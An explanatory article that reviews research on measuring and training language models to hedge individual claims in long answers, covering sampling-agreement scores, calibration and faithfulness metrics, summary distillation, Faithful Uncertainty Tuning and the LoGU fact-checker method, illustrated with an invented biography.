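# Training language models on their own uncertainty to hedge claims in long answers

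## Claims, repeated sampling and hedged answers

Large language models write text one word or word-piece at a time, choosing each at random from the likely continuations. Ten requests for the same biography therefore produce ten somewhat different biographies. Some statements appear in all of them and others change, but the tone is usually equally assured throughout. Several research groups have tried to correct this mismatch with further training. They measure how far a model's repeated answers agree, or check each statement against an encyclopedia. They then rewrite the answers, either removing poorly supported statements or adding a hedge such as "probably", and train the model on the rewritten text. If the training works, the model hedges in the right places on the first attempt, without repeated sampling.

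Much of the earlier research on confidence in language models dealt with short answers, for which one confidence score is enough. Long answers contain many statements that can differ in accuracy. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that biographies written by three commercial systems contained 26 to 41 pieces of information on average. In ChatGPT's biographies, 40% of the sentences mixed correct and incorrect information. Accuracy fell towards the end of an answer. It also fell for obscure people, from 80% to 16% in ChatGPT's case. A single hedge over the whole biography would cast too much doubt on a nationality that is almost certainly right and too little on a prize that is probably wrong. Each claim, meaning one checkable statement from the answer, therefore needs its own confidence score.

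### Splitting an answer and checking the pieces

Much later work borrows the procedure of Min and colleagues. First, a language model reads the answer and lists its claims, each a short sentence with one piece of information. Then, for each claim, a search component fetches passages from a chosen reference text, here Wikipedia, and a language model reads the passages and the claim followed by "True or False?". The likelier reply becomes the verdict, supported or unsupported. One variant adds a second test, based on how well a separate model predicts the claim's own words, and passes a claim only if both tests do. For an answer $y$ with claims $A_y$ and a reference text $C$, the score is

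$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbb{1}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,]$$

and a model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the questions it does not refuse. Human checkers arrived at 58.3% for ChatGPT. The score rewards precision only, so a model that writes three safe claims can beat one that writes forty useful ones.

The procedure assumes that support is never a matter of opinion, that all claims matter equally and that the reference text does not contradict itself. These assumptions hold reasonably well for biographies checked against Wikipedia, but not for contested subjects. "Unsupported" is also broader than "false", because it includes claims that the reference text never mentions. Min and colleagues checked 30 claims labelled unsupported by hand and found that three were annotators' mistakes, typically over details missing from the person's own Wikipedia page.

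With the best variant for each system, their automatic checker came within two percentage points of the human score. Wrongly passed and wrongly failed claims cancel out in that total, and the checker was less reliable on single claims, which matters when single verdicts are used as training data. Newer checkers seem more consistent. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) gave the same items to two models, whose verdicts matched on 89 to 92% of claims and 82 to 85% of whole sentences. Splitting answers into claims seems more reliable than checking them. When the researchers read 410 extracted claims themselves, they found one that misstated the original answer and three claims that the extraction had missed.

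### Two ways to count agreement

A fact-checker needs a reference text. Repeated sampling needs only the model. For a claim $c$ in the original answer and $N$ further samples $R_1,\dots,R_N$ drawn with the same prompt, the agreement score is the share of samples that entail the claim, which is to say that the claim follows from them. Fan, Duan and Xu (2026), in *IUQ*, write it in its plainest form:

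$$S(c)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\,R_k \Rightarrow c\,]$$

A second model judges each pair of sample and claim. It may be another large language model or a smaller classifier for natural language inference (NLI), which predicts whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither.

Other work counts the samples that do not contradict the claim. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, define a model's confidence this way:

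$$\text{conf}(c)=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\,c \text{ contradicts } R_k\,]$$

The method was designed for short factual questions, where every sample answers the same question. A sampled birth year, for example, either matches the original or conflicts with it, so the two formulas give nearly the same number. When answers are long, a sample can also leave out the birth year, and then the two formulas give different numbers.

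An invented case makes the difference visible. Suppose a model writes that Edda Varnholt is an Austrian hydrologist, that she studied at the University of Graz, that her birth year is 1948 and that she received the Linden Medal. Ten more samples then give these counts:

| Claim | Truth | Entail it | Do not mention it | Contradict it | Share entailing | Share not contradicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
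| Nationality: Austrian | true | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Profession: hydrologist | true | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| University: Graz | false | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Birth year: 1948 | true | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Award: Linden Medal | false | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The two scores differ for the medal. None of the eight samples mentions it, so none contradicts it, and the second formula gives this invented prize the same high score as the nationality. The true birth year scores lower than the prize because every sample gives a birth year, and six of them give a different one.

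Omissions of this kind are common in real answers. Bouchard and colleagues found that a set of sampled answers contained between 2.2 and 3.2 times as many distinct claims as the original answer alone. With ten samples of similar length, this means the average distinct claim appears in fewer than half of them. *LUQ* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) favors entailment over non-contradiction because a sample that doesn't contradict a claim may simply be irrelevant to it. Its score is a hybrid of the two, which ignores the classifier's output for "neutral" and divides the output for "entails" by the sum of the outputs for "entails" and "contradicts". A sample that omits the claim still gets a score, but both outputs behind it mean little in that case. When Bouchard and colleagues compared all three scores on five models and two sets of questions, plain entailment separated true from false claims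 best in all ten combinations. Below, "agreement score" means the share of samples that entail the claim, unless a paper counts agreement differently.

No counting method can catch the error in the university claim, because nine samples repeat it. In a typical case described by Fan and colleagues, a model gets a person's profession wrong early on and then invents other details of their life to match. The samples resemble one another even though the story is false.

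### Calibration and faithfulness

A hedged answer attaches some degree of confidence to each claim, and there are two things to compare it with. Calibration compares it with the truth. In a well-calibrated body of answers, about 70% of the claims stated with 70% confidence are true. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ claims into bands by stated confidence, takes the gap in each band $b$ between the share of true claims and the mean stated confidence, and weights each gap by the number of claims $n_b$ in the band:

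$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(b)-\text{conf}(b)\,\bigr|$$

Zero is perfect.

Faithfulness measures how well a claim's wording matches the model's own agreement score, whether or not the claim is true. To score the wording, Yona and colleagues define a claim's decisiveness as the probability a reader would give the claim based only on the answer's language. A flat assertion scores about 1, and "I think, but I'm not sure" scores much less. In practice a language model assigns this score, and their model's scores broadly matched survey data on how people read such phrases. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, use a fixed scale from psycholinguistic studies, in which "very likely" stands for 0.8 to 0.9 and "somewhat doubtful" for 0.3 to 0.4. At 0.2 the scale prescribes "almost impossible", which doesn't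 fit a medal that eight samples leave out but don't contradict. They built their training data from short answers, where this problem rarely arises.

With $D(a)$ for the decisiveness of claim $a$ and $C(a)$ for its agreement score, the faithfulness of an answer is 1 minus the mean gap:

$$F(y)=1-\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}|D(a)-C(a)|$$

Three versions of the Varnholt biography differ only in how they hedge. The first states every claim without hedging, the second hedges every claim at 0.6, and the third hedges each claim at its agreement score.

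| Version | Decisiveness of the five claims | ECE | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Uniform hedge | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| Matched to agreement | 1.0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.32 | 1.00 |

The flat version states all five claims with certainty, but only three are true, so its calibration error is 0.40. Its gaps from the agreement scores are 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8, which average 0.32 and give a faithfulness of 0.68. The uniform hedge is perfectly calibrated, since three of the five claims are true, but it doesn't help a reader tell which three. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, use a constant confidence of 0.6 to make the same point, that calibration does not imply discrimination, the ability to tell true from false. The matched version is perfectly faithful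 but still poorly calibrated. One of its two claims at 0.9 is false, so together they contribute 0.16 to the error. The true birth year at 0.4 adds 0.12, and the medal adds 0.04. Five claims are too few to estimate calibration in practice, but the calculation is the same for a larger sample.

Average faithfulness can mislead when comparing models, because a model whose claims nearly all have agreement scores around 0.95 can assert everything flatly and still score about 0.95. To address this, Yona and colleagues introduced conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG), which sorts answers into ten equal bands by agreement, averages faithfulness within each band, and then averages the bands with equal weight. A flat assertion with agreement $v$ has faithfulness $v$, so a model that never hedges averages 0.5 across the bands. They treat 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to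 its confidence. In their tests, five models answering short questions without special instructions scored 0.52 to 0.57, and asking for hedging raised the best score to 0.70. As of May 2026, their later paper put leading models at 0.5 to 0.7.

The 0.5 baseline is the score for asserting every claim flatly, but a model can ignore its confidence in other ways and score higher. A model that hedged every claim at 0.5 would be off by 0.25 on average and would score 0.75. One that picked its decisiveness evenly at random between 0 and 1 would score about 0.67. A result of 0.7 therefore does not prove that hedges carry much information, although a result near 0.5 does indicate that they carry almost none. A rank correlation between decisiveness and agreement helps to show whether hedges are informative, and *MetaFaith* (2025) reports one alongside cMFG.

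Empty bands cause a further problem. When the score is computed claim by claim, the Varnholt biography fills only four of the ten bands. The flat version then scores (1.0 + 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.2) / 4, or about 0.63, and the uniform hedge scores about 0.68. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, encountered this problem in models that write out long chains of reasoning, whose confidence often stays within a narrow range. They switched to bands that each hold the same number of answers, and weighted each band by its width. They also found that different measures of a model's internal confidence give different results for the same text, so a faithfulness score depends on which measure is used.

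### What sampling costs and what it catches

One could skip the training and compute agreement scores each time someone asks a question. Bouchard and colleagues give the best figures on how much computation that would take. They tested five models from Google, OpenAI and Meta on 500 requests for biographies and 400 questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. The entailment score with ten samples takes eleven extra runs of a language model per answer, ten to generate the samples and one to split the original answer into claims. An answer with about 25 claims then needs about 250 comparisons between claim and sample. On one modest graphics card, the comparisons took about 2.5 hours per model and question set, excluding the time to generate the text.

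Fewer samples would be enough. Going from one to three brought most of the gain, and going beyond five brought almost none. Even with five samples, a user would wait for six biographies, a step that splits the answer into claims, and more than a hundred comparisons to read one biography. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* that reasoning models need more computation still, since each sample requires another full chain of reasoning.

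These studies measure detection with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Ties count as half, and 0.5 is chance level. The Varnholt biography has three true and two false claims, which makes six true-false pairs. The entailment score orders four of them correctly, ties profession with university, and orders birth year and university incorrectly, for an AUROC of 0.75. The non-contradiction score has an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

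Real results for entailment are close to the first figure. Bouchard and colleagues report 0.72 to 0.79 on biographies and 0.67 to 0.72 on the science and geography questions. A score built from a graph of all the claims in all the samples gained at most about 0.01 and needed three times as many comparisons. Asking the model how sure it is of each claim takes less compute, but did clearly worse on biographies, at 0.59 to 0.69.

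Scores with an AUROC in the 0.70s are useful but far from reliable. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the lower-scoring half of the claims in biographies written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of correct claims rose from 72% to about 90%. But filtering also removes correct claims. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% required discarding 52% of the correct answers. This is a good reason to hedge doubtful claims instead of removing them, at least where they are useful to the reader.

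### Moving the cost into training

Training removes the need to sample repeatedly for every new answer. Developers run the slow sampling procedure once over a few thousand prompts, turn the results into target answers, and train the model to produce such answers directly. The targets may follow the model's agreement scores or a fact-checker's verdicts, and they may hedge weak claims or leave them out.

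Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on a prompt $x$ and a target answer $y$ by raising the probability of each word-piece $y_t$ in the target, given the prompt and the target text before it. It minimizes $-\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $\pi$ is the probability under the model. For Edda Varnholt, the target would be the hedged biography. The model gets no explanation of why the birth year is hedged and the nationality is not, so it has to learn the pattern from many such examples.

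Direct preference optimization (DPO) works on pairs: a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ to the same prompt. Its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss holds the model near the frozen copy. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. With the hedged biography as the preferred answer and the flat one as the rejected answer, the two texts share most of their content, and the training signal comes mainly from the hedges.

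## Training on agreement between a model's own samples

Fine-tuning a model to state its own confidence began with short answers. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, gave GPT-3 arithmetic questions and trained it to follow each answer with a confidence such as "61%". For each type of question, such as adding two three-digit numbers, they measured the share of 100 examples that GPT-3 answered correctly and used it as the label for all 100, rather than sampling repeated answers to each question. The labels were crude, since an easy question in a hard category got the same low confidence as the rest. After about 10,000 examples, mostly addition and subtraction, the model had to rate its answers to unfamiliar questions, such as a request for any prime number below 208. Its stated confidence was off by 16 percentage points on average, against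 31 for a constant guess fitted to the training questions. On multiplication and division it was off by 19 points and the constant guess by only 8.5, because those questions were only slightly harder for GPT-3 than the training questions. The wording of the labels hardly mattered, since replacing words like "low" and "highest" with arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" improved the results very slightly.

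### Calibration through a reader's forecasts

A paragraph with twenty claims has no single accuracy that could serve as its label. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, therefore define calibration by what a reader can predict after reading the text. A user sends a query $q$ and the model writes a long answer $z$. Later the reader faces a question $x$ on the same subject, such as the year of someone's birth, and uses the text to spread probability over the possible answers. Write $f(x,z)_y$ for the probability that the reader gives to answer $y$. The model is linguistically calibrated for this reader if the forecasts are calibrated. There are stricter and looser versions of the condition. The one that the experiments measure looks only at the reader's favorite answer $\hat y$, and requires for every confidence level $\beta$ that

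$$\Pr\bigl(\hat y \text{ is correct}\;\big|\;f(x,z)_{\hat y}=\beta\bigr)=\beta$$

This is ordinary calibration, applied to the reader's forecasts instead of the model's stated confidence. Whether the forecasts are calibrated depends on the reader as well as the model, because two people can interpret "fairly sure" differently.

The method includes a reader because people use such texts to make decisions. Suppose a doctor loses 1 point for a wrong diagnosis and 0.3 for leaving the question open. The doctor should then commit to a diagnosis only if their confidence is above 0.7. This rule works if answers that seem 70% likely from the text are right about 70% of the time. Band and colleagues show that, for choices of this kind, it is enough for readers' confidence to be calibrated on the answer they find most likely. In most of their tests, a language model stands in for the reader and is instructed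 to ignore any prior knowledge of the subject. Human readers gave similar results.

### Summary distillation

To train a model towards this goal, Band and colleagues begin with a method they call summary distillation. A language model takes questions from TriviaQA, a large collection of quiz questions with known answers, and turns each into an open request, such as one for a paragraph on the classic novel whose young hero hides in an apple barrel on a ship (*Treasure Island*). Llama 2 7B, the model to be trained, then writes eight paragraphs in response to each request. It samples them at a temperature of 0.7, which makes them somewhat more alike than sampling at its raw probabilities would. The prompt includes eight example paragraphs on other subjects, which GPT-4 wrote and the researchers checked against Wikipedia.

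Next, Claude 2, a stronger model, reads the eight paragraphs and merges them into one. It attaches a confidence statement to each claim, either a percentage or a phrase such as "I am certain that", according to how many of the paragraphs contain the claim. With eight samples, the frequencies are multiples of 12.5%, so any finer percentage comes from Claude 2 and not from the count. Claude 2 counts implicitly while it writes, whereas the detection methods described earlier split the paragraphs into claims and test each claim against each sample. The procedure therefore needs only about nine model runs per query, but any counting mistakes end up in the training data.

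Finally, the researchers fine-tune the base version of Llama 2 7B on 10,000 query-summary pairs. The training text does not include the eight samples, so the model has to learn to predict from the query alone how much its own samples would have agreed.

For example, a model that had been through this stage and the reinforcement learning described below wrote a biography of the racing car designer Rory Byrne. The biography gives a 75% chance that he was chief designer for teams like Ferrari and McLaren, and a 50% chance that he designed cars for teams like Williams, Benetton and Lotus. It also expresses uncertainty in words about whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland. The hedges vary from sentence to sentence, as intended, but one percentage can cover several claims. The 75% applies to both Ferrari and McLaren, although the model's confidence in each might differ greatly.

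### Reinforcement learning with the correct answers

Summary distillation never looks at the correct answers to the quiz questions. The next stage does. The fine-tuned model writes a paragraph, and smaller models that imitate the reader extract the possible answers from it and give each one a probability. The reward is the logarithm of the probability on the correct answer $y$:

$$R=\log f(x,z)_y$$

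This reward is highest on average when the stated percentage matches how often the answer is right. Suppose a certain kind of question has two possible answers, and the model's preferred answer is right 70% of the time. If the paragraph says 70%, the average reward is $0.7\log 0.7+0.3\log 0.3$, or about −0.61. If it says 50%, the average is −0.69, and if it says 90%, the average is −0.76. A flat assertion gives the other answer a probability of zero, so whenever the assertion is wrong, the reward is the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. Band and colleagues replace zero with 0.0001 to keep the reward finite, which gives the flat assertion an average of −2.76.

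This stage used 40,000 further questions, plus 20,000 to train the imitation readers. For comparison, the researchers also trained Llama 2 7B for accuracy alone. They fine-tuned it on unhedged paragraphs and then used reinforcement learning to reward paragraphs that contained the correct answer. The table shows the results with a simulated reader on about 11,300 TriviaQA questions that the models had not seen.

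| Version of Llama 2 7B | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on unhedged paragraphs | 61.2% | 0.388 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning for accuracy | 63.3% | 0.367 |
| No training, eight summaries shown in the prompt | 61.4% | 0.257 |
| Summary distillation | 61.0% | 0.166 |
| Summary distillation, then reinforcement learning with the log score | 64.7% | 0.108 |
| Eight fresh samples and a Claude 2 summary for every question | 63.7% | 0.112 |

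The unhedged models state every answer with certainty, so their calibration error equals their error rate. After SFT on unhedged paragraphs, 38.8% of answers were wrong, which gives an ECE of 0.388. As with the Varnholt biography, assigning 61% confidence to every answer would bring the error close to zero, so the drop in ECE doesn't prove that the hedges are on the right claims. The researchers' plots of accuracy against confidence are better evidence. The trained models used a wide range of confidence levels, and accuracy rose roughly in step with them.

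Most of the improvement comes from summary distillation, which cut the calibration error from 0.388 to 0.166 and barely changed accuracy. Training on 10,000 summaries also worked much better than showing the untrained model eight of them. But new summaries that Claude 2 writes for each test question are better calibrated than the trained model's single-pass answers, and 2.7 points more accurate. Some of that extra accuracy probably comes from voting, since an answer that most of the eight paragraphs share is more often right than the answer in any one of them.

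Reinforcement learning closes this gap, and the resulting model does about as well in one pass as the eight-sample procedure. However, this training also uses correct answers, so the result of 0.108 comes from combining agreement with correctness, compared with 0.166 for agreement alone.

The test and the reward also cover only one claim in the paragraph, the answer to the quiz question behind the query. Hedges on other claims don't affect either one. On biographies, where the researchers checked every claim, the calibration error was higher.

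### Faithful Uncertainty Tuning

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), the method of Eikema and colleagues, keeps every sample as it is and only adds a hedge, whereas summary distillation merges the samples into one answer. Their aim is faithfulness, so they never use correct answers. A model that is confidently wrong before training should remain so afterwards.

For each question, the model writes ten answers. The researchers sample directly from its probabilities, because a lower temperature, or always taking the likeliest word, would make the answers look more consistent than those probabilities warrant. Each answer then becomes a candidate for training. An NLI classifier checks how many of the other nine answers contradict the candidate, and the agreement score is the share that do not. The count excludes the candidate because it never contradicts itself, so including it would give even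 a one-off guess a score of at least 0.1.

A fixed table, which the researchers based on a review of how people interpret expressions of probability, turns the score into a phrase. Nine comparisons can produce ten different scores, which fall into the nine steps as follows:

| Agreement score | Samples out of nine that do not contradict the answer | Phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0 | impossible |
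| 0.1 to 0.2 | 1 | almost impossible |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 2 | unlikely |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 3 | somewhat doubtful |
| 0.4 to 0.55 | 4 | possible |
| 0.55 to 0.7 | 5 or 6 | likely |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 7 | quite likely |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 8 | very likely |
| 0.9 to 1 | 9 | certain |

Suppose the question is Edda Varnholt's year of birth, and four of the ten answers give 1948, three give 1951, two give 1946 and one gives 1939. Each answer of 1948 matches three of the other nine, so its target uses the hedge "somewhat doubtful". The targets use "unlikely" for 1951, "almost impossible" for 1946 and "impossible" for 1939. All ten targets are candidates for the training set. After training, the model is meant to give the four years in the same proportions as before, each with its own hedge. Whether it does may depend partly on a later step, in which the researchers balance the training data so that every confidence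 band is well represented, because this can change how often each year appears.

The hedge can be woven into the answer or added after it. Another language model, Mistral 12B, weaves it in by rewriting the answer, as in "It is very likely that Woody Allen was the director of Anything Else." A template appends it as a short sentence, such as "It is very likely.", and leaves the original answer unchanged.

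Eikema and colleagues trained three open models on 5,654 factual questions from PopQA. The questions they selected ask for directors, screenwriters, producers, authors, birthplaces and occupations. Preparing the data took 15 hours and fine-tuning one model took about two and a half, on a single high-end graphics card. The next table gives faithfulness, measured as cMFG, on 932 other PopQA questions.

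| Model | Before training | Before training, with a request to hedge | FUT, appended | FUT, interwoven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

GPT-5 judged the hedges and the contradictions, and its judgments agreed well with the researchers' own labels on samples of 100. Interwoven hedges worked better than appended ones for every model. Eikema and colleagues suggest they may be easier to learn because they read more naturally. The choice of phrases seems to matter little. A different scale, from "highly improbable" to "definite", gave 0.80 for the larger OLMo model, and so did a random mixture of both scales.

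These results compare well with the 0.5 to 0.7 that Yona and colleagues report for leading models. But the constant hedge at 0.5 described earlier would score about 0.75, more than Tülu 3 after training and only slightly less than the two OLMo models. The trained models use the whole range of phrases, so they clearly don't hedge uniformly, but the score alone is weak evidence of how well they choose among those phrases. In a variant of FUT, the researchers added an output layer to the 13B model that predicts the agreement score as a number. This version scored highest of all, at 0.81, even though it never predicted a score above 0.8 and rarely one above 0.7. The measure therefore seems to penalize a model only lightly for avoiding high confidence.

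#### What goes wrong

Eikema and colleagues found that 94 of the 13B model's 932 answers with interwoven hedges were less faithful than the untrained model's. The largest drops came on questions where the model's samples agreed strongly and the hedge was too cautious. This is largely to be expected, because the untrained model asserts nearly everything flatly. If both versions give the same answer with the same agreement score, the hedged one can be less faithful only when it expresses too little confidence. A hedge that expresses too much confidence is still closer to the agreement score than a flat assertion is.

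Fifty answers, some of which may be among the 94, had a faithfulness below 0.5, meaning that the hedge and the agreement differed by more than half the scale. In eight of them the hedge was "very likely" although most of the model's samples contradicted the answer, and in nineteen it was "impossible" or "almost impossible" although most samples did not contradict the answer. Appending hedges led to 196 answers with a faithfulness below 0.5, about 70% of which involved the same two phrases.

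The two phrases are common even when the model uses them correctly. They make up 54% of interwoven hedges on PopQA, where the untrained model answers only about a quarter of the questions correctly. When asked who directed the film *Two of Us*, the trained model replied that it was unlikely to have been Bryan Elsley. That may accurately reflect its probabilities, but it sounds like a denial to a reader who wanted a name. A person in the same position would probably say "I don't know, perhaps Bryan Elsley".

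Training also lowered the 13B model's accuracy on PopQA and two other question sets, by about 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points compared with the untrained model under the same prompt. The untrained model was more accurate when the prompt asked it to hedge, and the trained model scored up to 6.9 points below that. The accuracy measure is lenient, since it counts a reply as correct if a correct answer appears anywhere in it, even after "it is almost impossible that".

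All of these answers were short. At least 98% of the training answers contained a single claim, so the researchers skipped the step that splits answers into claims. They did not test the method on long answers, which they expect would require careful choices about how to divide a text into claims and where to put the hedges.

### Both methods applied to one biography

The Varnholt biography shows how much those choices matter. Assume that the ten further samples split over the birth year in the same way as the short answers above, with four for 1948, three for 1951, two for 1946 and one for 1939. Summary distillation would produce a target answer along these lines:

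> Edda Varnholt is Austrian. I am almost certain that she is a hydrologist and that she studied at the University of Graz. I estimate a 40% chance that she was born in 1948 and a 30% chance that she was born in 1951. There is perhaps a 20% chance that she received the Linden Medal.

FUT starts from the original answer and hedges each claim by the share of samples that do not contradict it. With interwoven hedges, the target would be:

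> It is certain that Edda Varnholt is Austrian. It is certain that she is a hydrologist. It is very likely that she studied at the University of Graz. It is somewhat doubtful that her birth year is 1948. It is certain that she received the Linden Medal.

The claim about the invented medal is rated "certain" because no sample contradicts it. Using the share of samples that entail the claim would instead rate it "almost impossible", which doesn't fit either. FUT's scale of phrases suits questions that every sample answers. For long texts, it would need at least one more phrase, such as "I have a vague recollection that", for claims that appear in few samples but aren't contradicted by the others.

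Summary distillation handles the Linden Medal better because the summarizing model counts how often each claim appears in the samples. The summary can also include the rival birth year, which FUT's target leaves out. However, the summarizing model determines which claims are included. A set of samples contains many more distinct claims than a single answer, so a summary of normal length has to drop most of the rare ones. The medal may appear with a low percentage or not at all.

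Neither target casts much doubt on the University of Graz, even though it is wrong. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, give an idea of how common such errors are. They asked models from two families the same 100 TriviaQA questions and drew three more samples for each answer. One model made nine errors, and in four of them all three samples repeated the wrong answer. The other made eight errors, and all three samples repeated the wrong answer in two. The counts are small and three samples give only a coarse score, but the agreement would persist with more samples if the model really holds the wrong belief. A training set built on agreement would present such answers as certain.

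### Self-ratings and corrected scores

In the same experiment, Meyer and colleagues also had the models state their confidence in each answer. Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers far better than agreement did, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94 against 0.77 and 0.79. But it was less stable, shifting by 0.04 to 0.08 on average when the researchers asked about the same answers again with an equivalent prompt. In a sample of 100 biography claims, they found that stated confidence differed only modestly between supported and contradicted claims. Bouchard and colleagues also found that self-ratings were weaker than agreement on biographies. The advantage of self-ratings may therefore be limited to short answers.

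In *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024) build training data for short answers from the model's ratings of its own answers. They use two sizes of Google's Gemini 1.0, each with and without instruction training. The model answers a question four times. They then prompt it separately to judge whether each answer is true or false. Its raw confidence in an answer is the probability of "true" divided by the combined probability of "true" and "false".

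The researchers then correct this raw score. Using 1,000 to 2,000 set-aside questions with known answers, they fit a curve that converts each raw score into the share of answers with that score that were correct. They use isotonic regression, which never lets the curve fall as the raw score rises, so the correction preserves the model's ranking of its answers, apart from ties. They then convert the corrected score into words using a table based on a survey, in which 0.9 becomes "almost certain" or "highly likely" and 0.5 becomes "chances are about even". FUT uses a different scale, on which 0.9 means "very likely" and 0.5 means "possible".

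After SFT on roughly 4,000 to 12,500 such answers, all four versions of the model produced well-calibrated hedges on new questions from the same sets. Removing wrong answers from the training data made no significant difference. Chaudhry and colleagues say the method works best for answers with a single claim. It also depends on the model's initial self-ratings being reasonable. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the ratings were too poor for the correction to make them usable, so the researchers left that set out of the training.

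They also compared placing the hedge before, inside and after the answer, and calibration was best with the hedge at the end. They argue that this is because a hedge at the end, unlike an earlier one, cannot influence which answer the model gives. In FUT, however, interwoven hedges did better than appended ones, even though a phrase like "It is very likely that" commits the model to a confidence before it gives the answer. The two experiments used different models and sources of confidence, and one measured calibration while FUT measured faithfulness, so it is hard to say which difference explains the conflicting results. The hedge's position may matter less in long answers, because a hedge at the end of one claim still comes before the next and can influence everything that follows.

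Developers can correct sampled agreement in the same way as self-ratings. They sample the model repeatedly on questions with known answers, measure how often answers at each level of agreement are right, and base the hedge in the target answer on that share instead of the raw score. If answers supported by nine out of ten samples are right only 70% of the time, the hedge becomes "likely" instead of "very likely". This makes the hedges better calibrated on average but less faithful, because they now reflect past accuracy rather than how much the model's samples agree.

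Such a correction assigns the same confidence to any two claims with the same score. In the Varnholt biography, the true profession and the false university are each supported by nine of ten samples, so a corrected target would lower the confidence in both by the same amount. For the model to learn to hedge only the university, the training data must contain information about the individual claims that the model's samples do not provide.

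## Training on fact-checker verdicts

A fact-checker can catch errors that the model repeats across its own samples, such as the University of Graz. *LoGU* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) builds its training data from fact-checker verdicts to correct two faults. Models seldom hedge, even about things they are likely to get wrong, which the researchers call uncertainty suppression. When models do hedge, they often cast doubt on facts they know, which is called uncertainty misalignment. LoGU addresses the first fault with supervised fine-tuning, to make hedges common, and then the second with preference training, to put them in the right places.

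The model outputs either a flat claim or a statement that it doesn't know, never a degree of confidence such as "70%" or "quite likely". Yang and colleagues argue that people find this easier to interpret and closer to how they normally talk.

### From verdicts to target answers

The model first answers a question as usual. GPT-4o then follows the FActScore procedure to split the answer into claims and check them against passages from Wikipedia or a Google search. Yang and colleagues call the claims that fail "refuted", although the passages may not mention some of them.

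Next, GPT-4o rewrites refuted claims using ten set patterns and joins all the claims into a fluent text. The rewriting usually removes the wrong detail and keeps the topic. For instance, a sentence that gives a wrong date of birth for the actor Kang Ji-hwan becomes "I do not know when Kang Ji-hwan was born," whereas FUT would keep the date and add a hedge. If a claim contains no detail to remove, the rewritten version begins with "It is unclear whether" and repeats the claim in full.

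Because GPT-4o rewrites the claims one by one, the assembled text can contradict itself. One published training answer says that Leibniz developed calculus independently of Newton, then expresses doubt about whether he invented "the Leibniz calculus". It also says it is unclear whether he made significant contributions to physics and diplomacy. Leibniz served as a diplomat and did important work in mechanics, so the model's original statement was right and the verdict was probably wrong. Training on this answer teaches the model to express doubt about a claim it had originally stated correctly.

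### Hedging some errors and deleting the rest

An answer with many errors would turn into a long list of things the model doesn't know. To keep it readable, Yang and colleagues set a target share of hedged claims, $\alpha$. If an answer has $|C_s|$ supported and $|C_{ns}|$ refuted claims, the number of refuted claims they hedge is

$$\min\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,|C_s|,\;|C_{ns}|\right)$$

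They pick these claims at random and discard the other refuted claims. Take an answer with 12 supported claims, 8 refuted claims and $\alpha = 0.2$. The fraction is 0.2/0.8, or a quarter, which gives 3 hedged claims for the 12 supported ones. The target answer therefore states the 12 supported claims, hedges 3 refuted ones and leaves out the other 5, so a fifth of its 15 claims are hedged.

LoGU trains the model to omit claims as well as hedge them. The paper describes this explicitly, but the public code does not help confirm it. The project page documents scripts for generating and scoring answers, and it lists the training data as "Coming Soon!".

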